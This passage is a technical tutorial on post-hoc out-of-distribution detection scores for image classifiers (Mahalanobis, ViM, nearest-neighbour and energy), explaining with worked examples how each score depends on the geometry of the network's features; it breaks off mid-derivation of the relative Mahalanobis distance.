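# Mahalanobis, ViM, nearest-neighbour and energy scores for out-of-distribution detection, and how they depend on feature geometry

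## What is a post-hoc detector, and what is the geometry of features?

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs that come from a different source than a machine-learning model's training data. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. A picture from the same source as the training data is in-distribution (ID), and a picture from another source is out-of-distribution (OOD). A post-hoc detector computes a score from a trained network's internal values or outputs, without retraining the network. Four common scores are Mahalanobis distance (MDS), virtual-logit matching (ViM), nearest-neighbour distance (kNN) and energy. How well each one works varies a great deal from network to network.

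Detectors are necessary because an ordinary classifier cannot reject an input. It is designed on the closed-set assumption that every input belongs to one of the known classes. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a model trained only on cats and dogs. Given a fox, the model will still output "cat" or "dog". Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, add that models can attach misleading confidence values to such answers, a particular worry in safety-critical uses.

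### From an image to a decision

Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier is a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, and someone gives it the photograph of the fox. Layer by layer, the network turns the pixels into a list of 2,048 numbers. This list is the feature, written $z$, and it is a point in a space with 2,048 dimensions. The last layer, the classifier head, multiplies the feature by a matrix $W$ and adds a constant vector $b$. The result, $Wz + b$, has one number per class, called a logit. Say the logits for the fox are 4 for "dog" and 1 for "cat". The usual final step, the softmax, exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials, which here gives a 95% probability of "dog". The probabilities of the two classes always add up to one, so the classifier can't assign any probability to "neither".

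A post-hoc detector leaves all of this unchanged and also computes a score $S$ from the feature, the logits or both, which it compares with a threshold $\lambda$. If $S \geq \lambda$, the system flags the fox as unfamiliar; otherwise it keeps the label "dog". Here, a higher score means the input is more likely to be OOD. Many papers use the opposite sign, which gives the same decisions as long as the comparison is also reversed.

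One might instead collect unfamiliar pictures and train a second classifier to spot them. Valdenegro-Toro advises against this unless the unfamiliar data are known in advance: the range of possible OOD inputs is practically endless, and such a classifier tends to fail on kinds it never met in training. Post-hoc scores avoid the problem because they need only the trained network and, for some of them, its training data. (In benchmarks the separation is less clean. Where a method has settings to tune, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tuned them on a held-out set containing both ID and OOD images.)

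An out-of-distribution input is near-OOD if it closely resembles the training data and far-OOD if it clearly doesn't. For the cat-and-dog network, a fox is near-OOD and a handwritten digit is far-OOD. According to *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026), post-hoc methods are now highly effective on far-OOD inputs but still noticeably weaker on near-OOD ones, because a near-OOD image activates class-specific features in much the same way as a familiar image does.

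The boundary between near-OOD and far-OOD is a convention that varies between papers. For networks trained on ImageNet, a standard large collection of photographs, Krumpl and colleagues count the test sets SSB-Hard and NINCO as near-OOD, and iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O as far-OOD. Valdenegro-Toro lists iNaturalist and OpenImage-O as near-OOD. They also define OOD differently. Krumpl and colleagues restrict the term to new classes, whereas Valdenegro-Toro also includes cases such as a dog of a breed missing from the training set. It is therefore safer to compare results by the name of the test set than by its near or far label.

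### FPR95 and AUROC

Nearly every experiment on these scores reports two figures. The first is FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) defines it as the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower values are better.

Suppose a detector gives ten unfamiliar images the scores 4, 7, 9, 10, 11, 12, 15, 18, 20 and 31. Of the twenty familiar images used to set the threshold, twelve score below 4, seven score between 5 and 6, and one scores 14. A threshold of 8 accepts nineteen of the twenty familiar images, or 95%. It also accepts two of the ten unfamiliar images, those that scored 4 and 7, so the FPR95 is 20%.

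AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen ID input, with ties counted as half. In the invented case there are 200 such pairs, and the unfamiliar image has the higher score in 187 of them, so the AUROC is 93.5%. Guessing would give 50%. The detector looks rather good by this measure, even though the other measure shows that it admits a fifth of the unfamiliar images. Something similar happened with real data when Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits, tested it on pictures of clothing, and scored each image by how evenly the network spread its probabilities over the classes. The AUROC was 0.97, but the network still assigned a high probability to a single digit for some of the clothes.

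*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) points out that some papers treat ID inputs as the "positive" class when computing FPR95 and others treat OOD inputs as positive, so two figures under that name can be different metrics. If OOD is positive, the threshold has to catch 95% of the unfamiliar images, which in the invented case means all ten. The threshold drops to 4, and eight of the twenty familiar images then set off a false alarm, so the same scores now give an FPR95 of 40%. Every FPR95 quoted from here on treats ID as positive. AUROC does not have this problem, since swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the score leaves it unchanged.

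Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the largest softmax probability as a baseline for predicting both whether the classifier has made a mistake and whether an input comes from a different distribution. However, this score poorly distinguishes OOD images from ID images that the classifier gets wrong. Krumpl and colleagues measured this across 56 networks. The baseline separated OOD images from correctly classified ID images with an AUROC of 90.72%, but from misclassified ID images with only 67.70%. For the kNN score, which works on features, the two figures were 89.13% and 83.96%.

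### The shape of the training features

Three of the four scores (MDS, kNN and ViM) use the feature before the head reduces it to logits. What they can detect depends on where the network places the training features in feature space. "Feature geometry" means the shape of the cloud of points that these features form.

The basic description of the shape is the covariance matrix. With $N$ training features $z_i$ and their mean $\mu$, it is

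$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (z_i - \mu)(z_i - \mu)^{\top}.$$

For any unit vector $u$, $u^{\top}\Sigma u$ is the variance of the features along $u$. A covariance matrix has a set of mutually perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which the features are uncorrelated. The variance along each eigenvector is its eigenvalue. The eigenvalues in decreasing order, $\lambda_1 \geq \lambda_2 \geq \dots$, form the spectrum, and their sum, the trace, is the total variance.

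For example, features with three dimensions might have variances of 16.5, 0.5 and 0.01. The standard deviations are the square roots, about 4.1, 0.7 and 0.1, so the cloud of features is long, narrow and flat. Such very unequal variance is called anisotropy, while a cloud with the same variance in every direction is isotropic.

The covariance does not use the class labels. Bringing them in splits it into two parts. The deviation of a feature from the overall mean is the sum of two steps, one from the overall mean to the mean of the feature's own class, $\mu_c$, and one from there to the feature itself. Averaged over a class, the second step is zero, so the cross terms vanish and the covariances add exactly:

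$$\Sigma = \Sigma_B + \Sigma_W, \qquad \Sigma_B = \sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c\, d_c d_c^{\top},$$

where $C$ is the number of classes, $p_c$ the share of training data in class $c$, and $d_c = \mu_c - \mu$ the step from the overall mean to the class mean. The between-class part, $\Sigma_B$, records how far apart the class means lie. The within-class part, $\Sigma_W$, records how much the members of a class differ from one another.

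The between-class part has rank at most $C-1$, meaning that it has variance in at most $C-1$ independent directions. This is because it is built from the $C$ vectors $d_c$, which sum to zero when weighted by $p_c$, so any one of them follows from the rest. With cats and dogs, the two class means lie on a line and the rank is one. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the rank is at most 999, so the class means do not differ in at least 1,049 of a ResNet-50's 2,048 dimensions. Any variance in those dimensions comes from within the classes.

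The within-class share of the variance depends on the training data. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, trained ResNet-50 networks on eight narrow image collections, each with a single kind of subject. Within-class variance was at most 7% of the total for five of them, but 89.5% for a collection of rock photographs. In the limiting case, called neural collapse, it disappears.

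### Counting the directions that matter

Rank overstates how many dimensions a cloud like the splinter effectively fills. Its rank is three because all three variances are above zero, but nearly all the variance lies along one line. Several measures replace this whole-number count with one that varies continuously. They first divide each eigenvalue by the total, $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$, to get shares of the variance that add up to one.

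The first measure is the exponential of the entropy of these shares, $\exp(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i)$. The entropy is largest when the shares are all equal. The second measure, the participation ratio, is $(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2$, which equals $1/\sum_i p_i^2$. The third is the trace divided by the top eigenvalue, $\sum_i \lambda_i / \lambda_1$. All three measures equal $n$ when $n$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero.

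| Variances | Exponential of entropy | Participation ratio | Trace over top eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.5, 0.5, 0.01 | 1.15 | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| 2, 2, 0, 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2, 1, 1, 0 | 2.83 | 2.67 | 2.00 |

Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, shows that the three measures belong to one family, derived from entropies that give progressively more weight to the largest eigenvalues. This is why the numbers never increase from left to right. The last measure depends only on the largest eigenvalue and the sum of all the eigenvalues, so it is the same for the second and third rows of the table. Del Giudice recommends the entropy version for general use and considers the last too insensitive for most purposes. All three come out too low when there are few data points relative to the number of dimensions, because a small sample exaggerates the differences between eigenvalues.

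An effective rank is hard to interpret without knowing both the formula and the matrix used to compute it. *The Effective Rank* (Roy and Vetterli, 2007) introduced the term for the exponential of the entropy, and Yang and colleagues use it in the same sense. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) uses it for the trace divided by the top eigenvalue. The same features may therefore have an effective rank of 1.15 under the first definition and 1.03 under the second. The choice of matrix also matters, because the original definition applies to the singular values of any matrix. For a covariance matrix, these are the variances. For the table of centred features, they are proportional to the standard deviations, which gives the splinter an effective rank of 1.67.

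These measures all give little weight to the direction with variance 0.01, but a detection score may give it a lot. Mahalanobis distance, for example, divides by the variance, so a deviation of a given size counts 1,650 times as much along that direction as along the direction with the largest variance.

Everything so far describes the cloud as a whole. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) describes the neighbourhood of a single point, by counting the directions in which the data spread out around it. The estimator that Janiak and colleagues use needs only the distances $r_1 \leq \dots \leq r_k$ from a feature to its $k$ nearest neighbours:

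$$\text{LID}_k = -\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log\frac{r_j}{r_k}\right]^{-1}.$$

The number of neighbours within a distance $r$ grows in proportion to $r$ along a line, to $r^2$ on a surface, and to $r^m$ in $m$ dimensions. In many dimensions, most of the $k$ neighbours therefore lie almost as far away as the last one. The ratios $r_j/r_k$ are then close to one, so their logarithms are close to zero and the inverse is large. With $k = 50$, the value Janiak and colleagues use in their main analysis, perfectly regular spacing gives estimates of 1.06 on a line and 2.12 on a flat surface, slightly above the true dimensions. They average the estimate over the dataset.

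LID can be lower or higher than effective rank. Points spread evenly around a circle have an LID of about one, because from any point you can move along the circle only forwards or backwards, but their effective rank is two because their covariance has two equal eigenvalues. The splinter, if sampled densely enough, has an LID of about three because it is three-dimensional around every point, but its effective rank is barely above one.

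### The same score on different networks

Janiak and colleagues applied the same Mahalanobis formula to twelve vision networks, with ImageNet as the familiar data, and averaged each network's FPR95 over five OOD test sets. The share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar ranged from 25.3% on the best network to 45.7% on the worst.

This is not limited to one score. Krumpl and colleagues ran 21 detectors on their 56 networks, all ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with different training recipes. The kind of OOD data explained the most variation in AUROC, 34.22%. The interaction between network and detector explained 21.05%, far more than either the network or the detector alone. Classification accuracy barely predicted AUROC, with a rank correlation of 0.04 over all networks and detectors. Since the networks shared an architecture and training images, the differences between them must come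 from what each recipe does to the network's features and outputs. Which properties of those features make a score work on one network and fail on another?

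## How does each of the four scores turn a feature into a number?

The energy score uses only the logits. MDS and kNN compare the feature with the training features, and ViM combines the logits with a summary of the training features. A constructed example with three-dimensional features is small enough to work out all four scores by hand.

The example classifier has two classes. The training features of class 1 are

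$$(5, 0, 0.1),\quad (3, 0, 0.1),\quad (4, 1, -0.1),\quad (4, -1, -0.1).$$

The class 2 features are those of class 1 with the sign of the first coordinate reversed. For a feature $z = (z_1, z_2, z_3)$, the head outputs $z_1$ as the logit of class 1 and $-z_1$ as the logit of class 2, so it ignores the second and third coordinates. The eight features have overall variances of 16.5, 0.5 and 0.01 along the three axes, so they form the splinter described earlier.

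### Energy

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, took this score from energy-based models. Such a model assigns each input a single number, its energy, which is low for data like the training data and high for other data. An ordinary classifier already provides a number of this kind. If the energy of an input paired with class $c$ is minus the logit $\ell_c$, then the energy of the input itself is

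$$E = -T\log\sum_{c=1}^{C} e^{\ell_c/T}.$$

The temperature $T$ is usually 1, and then there is nothing to tune. Higher energy means that the input is more likely OOD. (Liu and colleagues apply their threshold to $-E$, so in their paper higher values mean familiar.)

The log of the summed exponentials is a smoothed maximum. It is at least as large as the largest logit and exceeds it by at most $\log C$, which is 6.9 for 1,000 classes. When one logit is far above the rest, the energy is almost exactly minus that logit. In the example, the feature (5, 0, 0.1) has logits of 5 and −5 and an energy of −5.00. The eight training features have energies from −5 to −3.

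The largest softmax probability, the older baseline, is computed from the same logits but does not depend on their overall level. The fox's logits of 4 and 1 give a 95% probability of "dog" and an energy of −4.05. If both logits were ten higher, the probability would still be 95%, but the energy would be −14.05. With $T = 1$, the log of the largest softmax probability equals the largest logit plus the energy. Familiar inputs tend to have a high largest logit and a low energy, so the two terms partly cancel.

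Liu and colleagues give a real example from a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network gave a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number nearly the same softmax confidence, 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

Liu and colleagues argue that energy should be low for familiar inputs because training raises the logit of the correct class, which dominates the sum. Training makes low energy likely but doesn't guarantee it, because the loss depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same constant to all the logits of an input changes its energy but not the loss.

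### Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance is a much older statistical measure, which Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied to the features of neural networks. The method needs the mean $\mu_c$ of each class and the within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$, which all classes share. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean, measured in units of that covariance:

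$$\text{MDS}(z) = \min_c\, (z-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma_W^{-1}\,(z-\mu_c).$$

The inverse matrix is easier to understand along the eigenvectors $v_j$ of $\Sigma_W$, whose eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ are the within-class variances. The distance to one class mean is then a plain sum,

$$\sum_j \frac{\big(v_j^{\top}(z-\mu_c)\big)^2}{\lambda_j},$$

so each direction contributes its squared deviation divided by its variance.

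In the example, the class means are (4, 0, 0) and (−4, 0, 0). The deviations within class 1 are (1, 0, 0.1), (−1, 0, 0.1), (0, 1, −0.1) and (0, −1, −0.1). Class 2 has the same deviations with the sign of the first coordinate reversed. The shared covariance is therefore diagonal, with variances 0.5, 0.5 and 0.01. For the feature (5, 0, 0.1), the distance to the mean of class 1 is $1^2/0.5 + 0 + 0.1^2/0.01 = 3$. The other seven training features also score 3.

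Lee and colleagues justify the formula by a link between Gaussian distributions and the softmax. Suppose that the features of every class follow a Gaussian with its own mean and a common covariance $\Sigma$. Up to a constant, the log density of class $c$ at $z$ is minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance, which expands to

$$-\tfrac12 z^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}z + \mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}z - \tfrac12\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c.$$

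The first term, $z^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}z$, is the same for every class, so it cancels when Bayes' rule turns the densities into class probabilities. The remaining terms are linear in $z$, like the output of a classifier head before the softmax. Gaussian classes with a common covariance therefore lead to a softmax classifier, but the classes need not be Gaussian for such a classifier to work, because a linear head can separate classes of many other shapes. The cancelled term remains in the distance, so MDS can contain information that the class probabilities lack.

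To support the Gaussian assumption, Lee and colleagues assigned each test image to the class with the nearest mean by this distance. On three datasets, the accuracy matched that of the softmax classifier. This shows that the means and shared covariance are enough to tell the classes apart, but not that the features are Gaussian. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested the features of each class for normality and rejected it. MDS may still rank inputs usefully when the features aren't Gaussian, but it can no longer be read as a log density.

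The detector of 2018 did more than evaluate the formula once:

1. It took features from several layers of the network, averaging each layer's output over the positions in the image, and fitted class means and a covariance for each layer.
2. At each layer, it changed every pixel of the input by a small fixed amount, in the direction that reduces the distance to the nearest class mean, and then measured the distance again.
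3. It combined the distances from all layers in a weighted sum, with weights from a logistic regression.

Lee and colleagues used 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD images to tune the size of the pixel change and the weights. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and house numbers as the OOD data, the formula on the final feature alone had an FPR95 of 45.5%. Adding the pixel change lowered it to 7.7%, adding the other layers instead lowered it to 8.6%, and adding both lowered it to 3.6%. Tuning with adversarial images (ID images altered to mislead the classifier) in place of the OOD images raised the full method's FPR95 to 24.2%.

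*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) notes that researchers have since moved to using only the final feature. One reason is that the lower layers do not always help. When *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) included them for BiT, a ResNet variant trained on ImageNet, the average AUROC was 56%, compared with 86.6% for the final feature alone. The other reason is that the original method slows inference, by a factor of more than ten on small networks according to *XOOD* (2022). *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) omits the pixel change for this reason, since it requires computing a gradient for every input. Below, MDS means the formula applied once to the final feature.

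Even in this simple version, the covariance matrix often lacks full rank and so has no inverse. *Igeood* (2022) describes the usual remedy, a pseudo-inverse, which inverts only the non-zero variances. A deviation along a direction with zero variance then adds nothing to the score, even though no training feature deviated that way.

### Nearest-neighbour distance

The kNN score makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. Similar methods already existed for anomaly detection, where all normal data form a single class, and Sun and colleagues applied the idea to OOD detection for classifiers with many classes. Their method computes the feature of every training image, divides it by its length and stores the result. It treats a new input in the same way, measures the Euclidean distance to every stored feature and takes the $k$-th smallest distance as the score:

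$$r_k(z) = \left\lVert \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert} - \hat z_{(k)} \right\rVert,$$

where $\hat z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest stored feature. Some implementations use cosine distance instead. For vectors of length one, the squared Euclidean distance is exactly twice the cosine distance, so both produce the same ranking.

The distance $r_k$ measures how sparse the training features are around $z$. Normalised features lie on the surface of a sphere, which has $d-1$ dimensions if the features have $d$. The area within a small distance $r$ of a point grows like $r^{d-1}$, so an estimate of the density of the $n$ training features at $z$ is

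$$\hat p(z) = \frac{k}{n\,c\,r_k^{\,d-1}},$$

with a constant $c$ that depends only on the dimension. A larger $r_k$ means a lower density, so ranking by one is the same as ranking by the other. From this, Sun and colleagues prove that a threshold on $r_k$ gives the same decisions as an estimated Bayes classifier, one that compares the probabilities of ID and OOD. The proof assumes that OOD features are spread evenly over the region where training features are rare. A particular collection of unfamiliar images may well cluster in one part of that region, or lie outside it.

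The user has to choose $k$. If $k$ is 1, a single stray training feature makes everything near it look in-distribution. If $k$ is very large, the neighbourhood includes training features far from the test input. Sun and colleagues chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. Averaging the distances to all $k$ neighbours worked about as well as using the distance to the $k$-th alone.

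The right $k$ also depends on how many features are stored. When Sun and colleagues stored only a random 1% of the ImageNet training set, they reduced $k$ from 1,000 to 10. The tenth neighbour in the sample is about as far away as the thousandth in the full set, because both distances enclose the same share of the training features. The average FPR95 of a ResNet-50 barely changed, from 54.7% to 54.3%. *MahaVar* (2026) uses a 1% sample throughout but selects $k$ on validation data, which gives $k = 3$ for its ImageNet networks.

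The worked example uses $k = 1$ and keeps the features at their original lengths to simplify the arithmetic. Sun and colleagues found normalisation essential, and a later section explains why. The nearest neighbours of (5, 0, 0.1) are (4, 1, −0.1) and (4, −1, −0.1), both at a distance of $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2 + 0.2^2} = 1.43$. Each of the eight training features is 1.43 away from its nearest neighbour, not counting itself.

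### Virtual-logit matching

Wang and colleagues designed ViM to combine information from the logits with information that the logits lack. The method adds one artificial class for unfamiliar inputs to the classifier and computes that class's logit from the part of the feature that lies outside the main directions of the training data.

First, ViM moves the origin of the feature space to remove the constant $b$ from the logits $Wz + b$. The new origin is $o = -W^{+}b$, where $W^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $W$, and the logits become $W(z-o)$. This is exact if the rows of $W$ are linearly independent. If a network has more classes than feature dimensions, the rows cannot be linearly independent, and $o$ generally removes the constant only approximately.

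The method then collects the shifted training features $z_i - o$ as the rows of a matrix $X$ and computes the eigenvectors of $X^{\top}X$. The $D$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues span the principal subspace. This resembles finding the directions of largest variance, except that it measures lengths from $o$ and not from the mean of the features. If $R$ is the matrix whose columns are the remaining eigenvectors, the length of the residual is

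$$r(z) = \lVert R^{\top}(z-o)\rVert.$$

Residual lengths and logits can be on very different scales, so ViM multiplies the residual by a constant computed once for each network:

$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_i \max_c \ell_c(z_i)}{\sum_i r(z_i)}.$$

The sums run over a sample of training features. On average, the virtual logit $\alpha r$ is then as large as the largest real logit. Finally, the virtual logit joins the real ones in the softmax, and the score is the probability of the artificial class:

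$$\text{ViM}(z) = \frac{e^{\alpha r}}{e^{\alpha r} + \sum_c e^{\ell_c}}.$$

This formula hides a simple sum. Write $L = \log\sum_c e^{\ell_c}$, so that the energy (with $T = 1$) is $-L$. Dividing the numerator and the denominator by $e^{\alpha r}$ gives

$$\text{ViM}(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{L-\alpha r}}.$$

The right-hand side increases whenever $\alpha r - L$ increases. Ranking inputs by ViM is therefore the same as ranking them by

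$$\alpha r(z) + E(z),$$

the rescaled residual length plus the energy. AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the ranking, so they are the same for both forms. The ViM values below are in this second form, which is easier to interpret. The probability form invites a misreading, because a typical training feature, whose virtual logit is about as large as its largest real logit, gets a probability of up to about 50% for the artificial class.

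In the example, the head has no constant, so $o$ is the zero point. The sums of squares along the three axes are 132, 4 and 0.08. With $D = 2$, the principal subspace is the plane of the first two axes, and the residual length is the size of the third coordinate, which is 0.1 for every training feature. The largest logits of the training features average 4, so $\alpha = 4/0.1 = 40$. The feature (5, 0, 0.1) scores $40 \times 0.1 - 5 = -1$, and (3, 0, 0.1) scores $4 - 3 = 1$. All the training features have scores from $-1$ to $1$.

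ViM has two settings, $D$ and $\alpha$. Wang and colleagues used $D = 1000$ for features with more than 1,500 dimensions and 512 for smaller ones, and performance changed little over a wide range of $D$. They estimated the subspace from 200,000 random training images. They also tried multiplying $\alpha$ by various factors, which shifts weight between the residual and the logits. This improved detection on some OOD datasets, but no factor was better overall than the original $\alpha$.

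### Three test points

Suppose each detector flags any point that scores higher than all eight training features. The table gives the scores of three new points, with flagged values in bold.

| Score | Training features | A: (4, 0, 0.5) | B: (1, 0, 0) | C: (4, 0, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDS | 3 | **25** | **18** | 1 |
| kNN | 1.43 | 1.08 | **2.00** | 1.00 |
| Energy | −5 to −3 | −4.00 | **−1.13** | −4.00 |
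| ViM | −1 to 1 | **16** | −1.13 | 0 |

Point A matches the mean of class 1 in the first two coordinates, but its third coordinate is five times the usual size. MDS divides the squared deviation by the small variance of that axis, $0.5^2/0.01 = 25$. ViM multiplies the residual by 40 and adds the energy, $20 - 4 = 16$. For kNN, the deviation is small compared with the ordinary gaps between training features. A is $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.4^2} = 1.08$ away from (5, 0, 0.1), closer than any training feature is to its nearest neighbour. The energy is −4.00, the same as without the deviation, because the head does not use the third coordinate.

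kNN and energy both miss A, but kNN would flag it if its third coordinate passed 1.12, whereas energy would not flag it however far it moved along that axis. MDS flags such a point at 0.17 and ViM at 0.125. A deviation can therefore be large relative to the training data's spread in one direction and still have little effect on kNN, which weights all directions equally, and no effect on energy, which uses only the logits.

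Point B lies between the two classes, closer to class 1. It is 3 units from the class 1 mean along an axis with variance 0.5, so its MDS is $9/0.5 = 18$. Its distance to the nearest training feature is 2.00. Its logits are only 1 and −1, so its energy is well above the training range. All three scores flag B, but kNN would miss it if the features were normalised, because B points in almost the same direction as class 1.

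ViM misses B because it adds a residual term to the energy. B's residual is zero, so its ViM score is just its energy, −1.13. Each training feature has a residual of 0.1, which adds 4 to its score. B's energy is higher than the training features' energies by 1.9 to 3.9, which is less than 4, so B scores lower than all of them. This result depends on B's residual being exactly zero. If B had the usual third coordinate of 0.1, it would score 2.87 and ViM would flag it. More generally, an unusually small residual can offset unusually low logits in the sum.

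Point C lies in the middle of class 1, and no detector flags it. That is correct if C comes from a familiar image. But the network may also map an unfamiliar image to C, and then all four scores fail. Any other score computed from this feature alone would also fail, because it would give the same value to a familiar image at C. Point A differs from C only in the third coordinate, yet MDS and ViM reject A and accept C.

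### Storage and speed

The scores also differ in what they must keep from the training data. The counts below are for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images, with $D = 1000$ for ViM and an exact search for kNN. They exclude the network's computation of the feature and logits.

| Score | What it stores | Numbers stored | Multiplications per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | nothing | 0 | almost none |
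| ViM | new origin, residual directions, $\alpha$ | 2.1 million | 2.1 million |
| MDS | class means, inverse covariance | 6.2 million | 6.2 million |
| kNN, 1% sample | sampled training features | 26 million | 26 million |
| kNN, all images | every training feature | 2.6 billion | 2.6 billion |

The full set of features for kNN takes about 10 gigabytes at four bytes per number, and the 1% sample takes about 100 megabytes. *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025) points out that MDS storage does not grow with the number of training images. The paper estimated the class means and the covariance from 15,000 images.

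The figure of 6.2 million multiplications for MDS assumes an efficient implementation, which rescales the feature so that every direction has unit variance and then compares it with class means rescaled in advance. Evaluating the original formula separately for each of the 1,000 classes takes about 4.2 billion multiplications, roughly as many as the ResNet-50 itself needs. This probably explains why, with features already computed, Wang and colleagues' MDS code took 2,135 seconds to score 17,632 images on an ordinary processor, while their ViM code took 1.5 seconds.

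Other timings also depend on the implementation. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, measured 0.53 milliseconds per image for a small CIFAR-10 network, both alone and with energy scoring. ViM took 0.70, kNN 1.95 and MDS 2.83 milliseconds. MDS was slower than kNN, although it needs far fewer multiplications when applied to the final feature. With ten classes and 512 dimensions, it needs about 270,000, while an exact search through 50,000 training features needs 26 million. *A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) found that Mahalanobis scoring raised the total running time by 18% on a ResNet-50 but by 112% on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Energy added at most 5%.

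*Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization* reports more recent measurements, in which the differences in running time are small. Across four datasets, ViM took between 1% less and 4% more time than energy, MDS took 3% to 40% more, and kNN took 4% to 26% more. kNN's overhead was largest with the fastest network, which took 0.89 milliseconds per input, and smallest with the slowest, which took 36 milliseconds. For large networks, speed is therefore seldom a reason to prefer one of the four scores, though the memory that kNN needs for a full training set may be.

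## Which directions does the Mahalanobis score rely on, and why does it fail on some models?

As the previous section showed, MDS adds up one term, $(v_j^{\top}\delta)^2/\lambda_j$, for each eigenvector $v_j$ of the within-class covariance, where $\delta = z - \mu_c$ is the feature's deviation from the nearest class mean. A deviation of a given length therefore adds most to the score along the directions with the lowest variance. But those directions do not dominate the scores of familiar inputs. Since $\lambda_j$ is the average squared deviation of the training features along $v_j$, each term averages 1 over the training data, whatever the variance, so a network with 768 feature dimensions gives its training features an average score of about 768.

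To be detected, an unfamiliar input has to raise this sum by more than its random variation among familiar inputs. If the deviations are Gaussian, the scores of familiar inputs have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2 \times 768}$, or 39, and a threshold that accepts 95% of them lies about 65 above the average. To add that much, an input has to deviate by about eight standard deviations in a single direction, or by 0.29 standard deviations in each of the 768 directions. MDS is therefore good at detecting small deviations spread over many directions, and any deviation along a direction where familiar features hardly vary, but much worse at detecting moderate deviations in a few directions.

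### Signal that is useless for classification

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, found that the strength of MDS does not come from knowing the classes, even though Lee and colleagues derived it from a Gaussian classifier. They took a network trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the OOD data, and ranked the 512 directions of its feature space by variance. The full distance had an AUROC of 93.92%. The nine directions with the highest variance gave 88.09% on their own, and the other 503 gave 94.05%, slightly more than all 512 together.

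Those 503 directions contain little information about the classes. When Kamoi and Kobayashi used only these directions to classify CIFAR-10 images, they got 20.5% right, compared with 10% for guessing. They also tried a simpler score that ignores the class labels and measures the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features. It detected house numbers about as well as MDS. So MDS worked mainly because the house numbers deviated in directions that are of little use for classification.

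House numbers look very different from the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) studied a harder case in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, with a network trained on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. The class-free distance had an AUROC of 52.88%, barely better than chance, and MDS had 74.98%. The CIFAR-10 images had clearly larger terms than the CIFAR-100 images in the 120 directions of highest variance, but similar terms in all the others. Using only the top 76 directions raised the AUROC to 79.72%, and removing top directions lowered it.

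Ren and colleagues reproduced the problem in a simulation with 1,024 dimensions. Two familiar classes had means at −1 and 1 along the first dimension and a standard deviation of 0.25 in every dimension. The OOD points were centred at −3 and 3, eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean, so the first dimension alone separates them perfectly from familiar points. But the Mahalanobis score uses squared distance summed over all dimensions, so this shift adds only 64 to a score that averages 1,024 for familiar points. The score's standard deviation is 45 for familiar points and 48 for OOD points, which gives an expected AUROC of about 83.4%, close to the 83.13% that Ren and colleagues measured.

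### Subtracting the global distance

Their remedy is the relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD). It subtracts the class-free distance from the distance to each class mean and then takes the minimum:

$$\text{RMD}(z) = \min_c\,\big[(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma_W^{-1}(z-\mu_c)\big] - (z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu).$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of all the training features. Because Gaussian log density depends on Mahalanobis distance, RMD is, up to a factor and a constant, a log likelihood ratio between the best-fitting class and the training data as a whole.

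To see what the subtraction cancels, recall that $\Sigma = \Sigma_W + \Sigma_B$. If $\Sigma_W$ has an inverse, one can always choose new coordinates $y_j$ in which the within-class variance is 1 everywhere and the between-class part is diagonal, with entries $b_j$. The total variance along coordinate $j$ is then $1 + b_j$, and the relative distance to class $c$ becomes

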